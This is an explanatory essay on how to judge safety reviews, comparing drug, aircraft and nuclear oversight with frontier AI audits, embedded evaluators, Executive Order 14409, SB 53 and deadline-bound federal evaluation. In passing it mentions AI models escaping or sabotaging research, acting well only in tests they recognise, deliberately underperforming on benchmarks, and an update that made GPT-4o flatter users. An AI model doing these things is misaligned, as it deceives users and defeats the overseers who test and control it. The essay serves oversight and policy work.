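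The main engineering lesson from the 737 MAX also applies to AI. A change that gives a system more power should reopen the safety analysis, whether the change is to flight-control software or to the tools an AI agent can use.

Nobody can use the FDA's error rates, the number of lives lost to drug delays or the safety record of airliners to estimate what an AI approval law would achieve. The calculations behind aircraft certification don't carry over either, because they rely on backup parts failing independently. Two copies of the same AI model have the same flaws, so using one to check the other may add very little protection.

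Other lessons depend on whether the danger is an accident (a model makes a harmful mistake), misuse (a person uses a model to do harm) or loss of control (a model pursues its own aims and people can't stop it).

| Risk | What testers can measure before release | Evidence after release | Where review helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Error rates on realistic tasks | Often plentiful, if somebody collects it | Specific applications |
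| Misuse | Dangerous abilities and the strength of safeguards | Good for hosted models, poor for downloaded weights | Before release, especially of weights |
| Loss of control | Behaviour in tests that the model may recognise | Possibly too late to act on | During training and internal use |

Of the risks from AI, accidents are the most like the problems that drug and device regulators handle. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice to one user in 10,000, researchers can count the mistakes and compare versions. Requiring approval before release makes sense for risky applications such as diagnosis, while monitoring and liability may be enough for many others.

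The case for a power to block release is stronger for misuse, because one successful attack could do enormous damage and reviewers can measure at least some of the abilities that would help an attacker. Blocking a model helps most when no similar model is available elsewhere. Otherwise attackers can use the similar model, and the block mostly inconveniences legitimate users.

Approval before release is least suited to the risk of losing control of an AI model. A model could escape or sabotage research while it is still inside the company, and good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it won't. A better precedent is the permission that drug companies and aircraft makers need before they run dangerous tests. An AI regulator would have to check containment and monitoring before the developer gives a new model access to the company's research systems, which may be months before the public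 hears of the model.

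## How can a review that reduces risk be told from one that only follows procedure?

Outsiders usually learn only a few simple facts about a safety review, such as how many products it refused, how long its reports were and how fast the reviewers worked, and all three can mislead them about whether the review reduces risk.

The FDA rejects about 8% of the drugs that reach its final decision. That could mean the agency is too friendly with drug companies (regulatory capture), or that companies drop their worst drugs before applying. As the earlier worked example showed, we can't tell which from the rejection rate alone.

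Evidence of deterrence can be found in company records, which show when and why a company that expected a strict review abandoned or redesigned a product. If a regulator refuses nothing, and nobody can name a product that changed because of its reviews, capture by the industry is a more likely explanation than deterrence.

The length of a report doesn't show whether the review was careful. BP's 582-page oil-spill plan was careless, and a short report can be careful if its writers admit what they did not check. Speed isn't a clear sign either. The drugs that the FDA approved fastest had fewer safety problems later, probably because they were the easy cases.

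### Eight questions to ask about a review

These questions come mostly from the cases in earlier sections, so they naturally fit those cases. An outsider can check each answer by reading a document or asking a direct question, although a determined company can fake any of the answers.

**Can the result change the release?** Someone should hold written authority to stop a launch, and the company should be able to give a dated example of a bad result that delayed, restricted or changed a product. OpenAI's testers had misgivings about an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, but the company had no rule for acting on such misgivings and launched the update anyway. A company can fake an example by blaming safety concerns for a delay that had another cause, such as a shortage of computing power.

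One sign that a review reduces risk is a document, written before the tests, that states which results count as a failure and what happens if they occur. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large US government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had begun to register their plans in advance, only 2 did. Existing treatments had also improved, which left less room for new ones to help, but researchers who choose their measure after seeing the data can often find one that makes the treatment look good. The easiest way to fake such a commitment is to set a threshold so vague or so extreme that no product will ever clearly cross it.

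**Who chose and paid the examiner?** The contract shows who selected the examiner, who pays and who can end the arrangement. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more pollution at plants that researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Refusing payment removes only part of the conflict of interest, because the company can still choose a lenient examiner and decide whether to invite it back.

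One test is whether the examiner could see enough, and the best way to check is a public list of what the examiner asked for and did not get. FAA engineers saw the 737 MAX's flight-control software in fragments and never understood the whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for an audit that is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company. Auditors might study the best-behaved model out of dozens, or a test version with different settings from the live one. They might also approve a well-defended public service while thieves can reach the model's weights by another route. In one real case, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters worked but did not run on contractors' conversations. A company can exploit this kind of error by offering auditors deep access to one carefully chosen system.

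**Did the examiner have enough people and time?** An outsider can ask how many working days the examiners spent on the product and how many of them had worked with that technology before. Calendar time can overstate the work done, because a six-week review may include four weeks of waiting for system access. In Boeing's programme, about 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 people.

**Do the tests predict harm in use?** In a review that reduces risk, someone should have compared earlier test results with what later happened to users. The heart drugs in the CAST trial did very well on the measure that had won them approval, but patients who took them died more often than patients who did not. A weak test can look validated if its makers show only that it agrees with other tests that nobody has compared with real harm.

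One sign that a review reduces risk is that its tests are hard to prepare for. A product should do about as well on a version of the test that its maker has not seen. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in the laboratory but exceeded the limits on the road. If an examiner sends secret test questions to an AI model on the developer's servers, the developer can read them in its logs. Brundage and colleagues recommend running tests in secure environments where the developer can't watch them.

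**Did both the product and the test change after harm occurred?** Aviation changed both after the Cali crash, when the FAA added a better ground-proximity alarm to its requirements and new jets had to have one. A developer can appear to fix a fault by blocking only the exact example that reached the newspapers and leaving its tests unchanged, so the next fault of the same kind passes them.

### Grading how hard the examiners looked

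Accountants already distinguish limited assurance, which roughly means they noticed nothing wrong, from reasonable assurance, which means they gathered enough evidence to say the accounts are right. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, plus a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
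| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, training samples and staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

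The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 would be very difficult and AAL-4 was not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that examine AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain from more auditing. But the group openly says that the lower levels can find little. At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for how it works.

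Readers can use the table to judge the common claim that outsiders "tested" a model. METR's ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 were at best an AAL-1 review. Its autumn study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic was closer to AAL-2. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on computing and headcount. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The deeper access gave outsiders an estimate that did not come from Anthropic, though it was still imprecise.

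People can also read too much into a grade. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing the security of computer products, Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned the fourth of seven levels in 2002. The following summer, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in it. The grade described how thoroughly examiners had checked the product against a stated set of security requirements, but many buyers took it as a measure of how secure the product was. People could misread AALs in the same way. AALs also don't measure whether anyone acts on the findings, so a company could pass an AAL-4 audit of its factual claims and then ignore all the auditors' recommendations.

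### Evaluators inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators are the most serious attempt so far to give examiners enough access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has since become an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in the idea, but the argument holds because the attackers included an unreleased model.

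In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving evaluators employee-like access. They were to report incidents, assess training as well as finished models, and check whether the company kept its safety promises. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access".

More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want each company to admit several evaluators that it neither owns nor does other significant business with. Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do similar work, and be able to contact the board directly. They should be able to publish their evidence after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details, and they should keep their funding even if their conclusions are unwelcome.

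OpenAI published its own list of principles four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of them is that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company ignored its own policy.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in practice. In October it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment. Anthropic can still require them to remove sensitive material from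 what they publish, as it did with METR's study of research speed.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them.
- METR is to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.
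- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but says it falls well short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

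Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and sets out the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the embedded staff and decides on each request for more access. It can ask Transluce to remove confidential material from the report, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce takes no payment, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Transluce will also tell the public which requests OpenAI refused, which outsiders need to know to judge the review.

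Apollo's staff also can't publish what they learn from talking to OpenAI employees unless they can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, though they can say when OpenAI declines to confirm it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Conversations matter because employees know which questions an outsider has failed to ask. Some Boeing employees had asked the right questions about a faulty sensor, but the FAA never heard about their questions.

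OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It may do so, since the first pilots are short. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, thinks the company is quietly abandoning Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027. Its terms will be better evidence of whether the arrangement is deepening than either side's predictions.

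### What nuclear inspectors can do that AI evaluators can't

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but nuclear power is a closer one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and has kept them at every operating plant since shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. Federal rules entitle them to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", which is almost the phrase the AI companies now use.

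A nuclear operator, by contrast, can't refuse inspection. It must give the inspectors an office, but the NRC hires them and pays them from fees that all operators must pay. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC normally moves inspectors to another site after seven years at most, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. If inspectors find something serious, the NRC can order the operator to shut down the reactor.

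METR and Transluce have none of this. They have access because a company invited them, and the company could end the arrangement or decline to renew it. They also have less to check against than nuclear inspectors, who compare a slowly changing plant with a detailed licence. AI evaluators mostly compare a fast-changing company with promises that the company wrote for itself.

Resident inspectors can still miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while inspectors worked on site. The NRC's own review found that its staff had considered the plant a good performer and had not followed up on warning signs. AI evaluators who work for months beside friendly, capable colleagues could easily make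 the same mistake.

Legal rights of entry would make embedded evaluation much stronger, but not sufficient. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

### Four regimes compared

The next table applies the eight questions to two older regimes and two newer ones for AI. The aviation column describes the system that certified the 737 MAX.

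| Question | US drug approval | Aircraft certification before 2019 | Executive Order 14409 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the result change the release? | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees |
| Threshold fixed beforehand? | Usually, in the trial plan | Yes, but the maker judged how severe each failure was | Set by the NSA and classified | Set by the developer in its own framework |
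| Examiner independent of the maker? | Mostly; companies run the trials and pay set fees | Often not; Boeing staff did much of the checking | Yes | No, unless the developer invites outsiders |
| Deep enough access? | Yes, including trial data and factories | On paper; information arrived in fragments | Access to the model; other details unpublished | The state mostly gets summaries |
| Do tests predict harm? | Well for common effects, badly for rare ones | Well for structures, badly for pilots' reactions | Unknown, and only for cyberattacks | Depends on the developer's tests |
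| Hard to prepare for? | Mostly, because patients' bodies decide the result | Partly; the conditions are published | Possibly, if the benchmark stays secret | No; the developer designs the tests |
| Enough staff and time? | Usually, with strain near deadlines | No | Doubtful; 30 days at most and no minimum | Not yet |
| Do product and test change after harm? | Yes, sometimes slowly | Usually, but too late for the second MAX crash | No published procedure | Incident reports, but no power to recall |

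One bad answer in a column can cancel several good ones, so adding up the good answers would be a mistake. Aircraft certification had a veto and strict numerical standards, but it failed because the people applying them had too little independence, information and time.

An outsider could have spotted part of the weakness in the FAA's review of the MAX before the two crashes. In October 2015, more than a year before the FAA certified the plane, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the agency had no effective way to work out how many people it needed to oversee the company staff to whom it delegated work. Anyone who asked about staff and time could have found this problem, but would not have learned about the flight-control software. Such questions can show where a review is weak, but not which product will fail.

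The reviews in the two AI columns have almost opposite weaknesses. The examiners under the executive order are independent, but developers can decline to take part. SB 53 is compulsory, but developers examine themselves against thresholds they wrote.

### When one agency sets the standard and applies it

The executive order does well on independence, except that the director of the NSA both sets the score that makes a model "covered" and decides which models have reached it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch a mistake. If the score is set too high, a dangerous model is never reviewed, and outsiders can't tell that it should have been.

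The FDA and the FAA also write the standards they apply, so combining the roles can't be the whole problem. But the FDA publishes its guidance and often the reasons for its decisions. Companies can appeal, and regulators in other countries examine many of the same drugs. An NSA decision on a secret benchmark has none of these checks. The benefit of secrecy is that developers can't easily train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on questions they have never seen.

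Liu suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models before the agencies make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their money doesn't come from AI developers. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so while they would probably catch technical errors, they might hesitate to say the NSA had set the wrong threshold. Publishing retired benchmark questions would let other researchers judge the standard without revealing the current test. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models, because the order gives none.

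### A deadline can let a model through untested

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that under this plan CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The law would therefore guarantee an evaluation before release only if CAISI had the capacity to finish on time.

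Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, and a full evaluation takes one team four weeks. That makes 30 models and 120 weeks of work a year. Two teams can do at most 104 weeks, so at least four models a year would be released without a full evaluation. The real number would be higher, because developers tend to release models close together. If three models arrived on the same day, the third would wait four weeks for a team, leaving two days to evaluate it under a 30-day deadline.

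Hiring a third team would help, and it would not cost much by government standards because there are so few leading developers. Khan thinks a government-run service could be both faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But money alone would not be enough, because there is no agreed way to measure some of the dangers, including loss of control. Khan also warns Congress against overriding state laws before the federal tests exist, because that would leave a period with neither.

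The default matters as much as the number of staff. America's 1938 drug law had the same default as OpenAI's proposal, but Frances Kelsey could still hold back thalidomide by declaring the application incomplete, because the FDA's 60 days to object restarted each time the company resubmitted it. An AI law could start the review period only when examiners have the access and information they asked for. Developers would then have a reason to cooperate quickly, but they would also need a way to appeal if an agency kept asking for more to avoid a decision.
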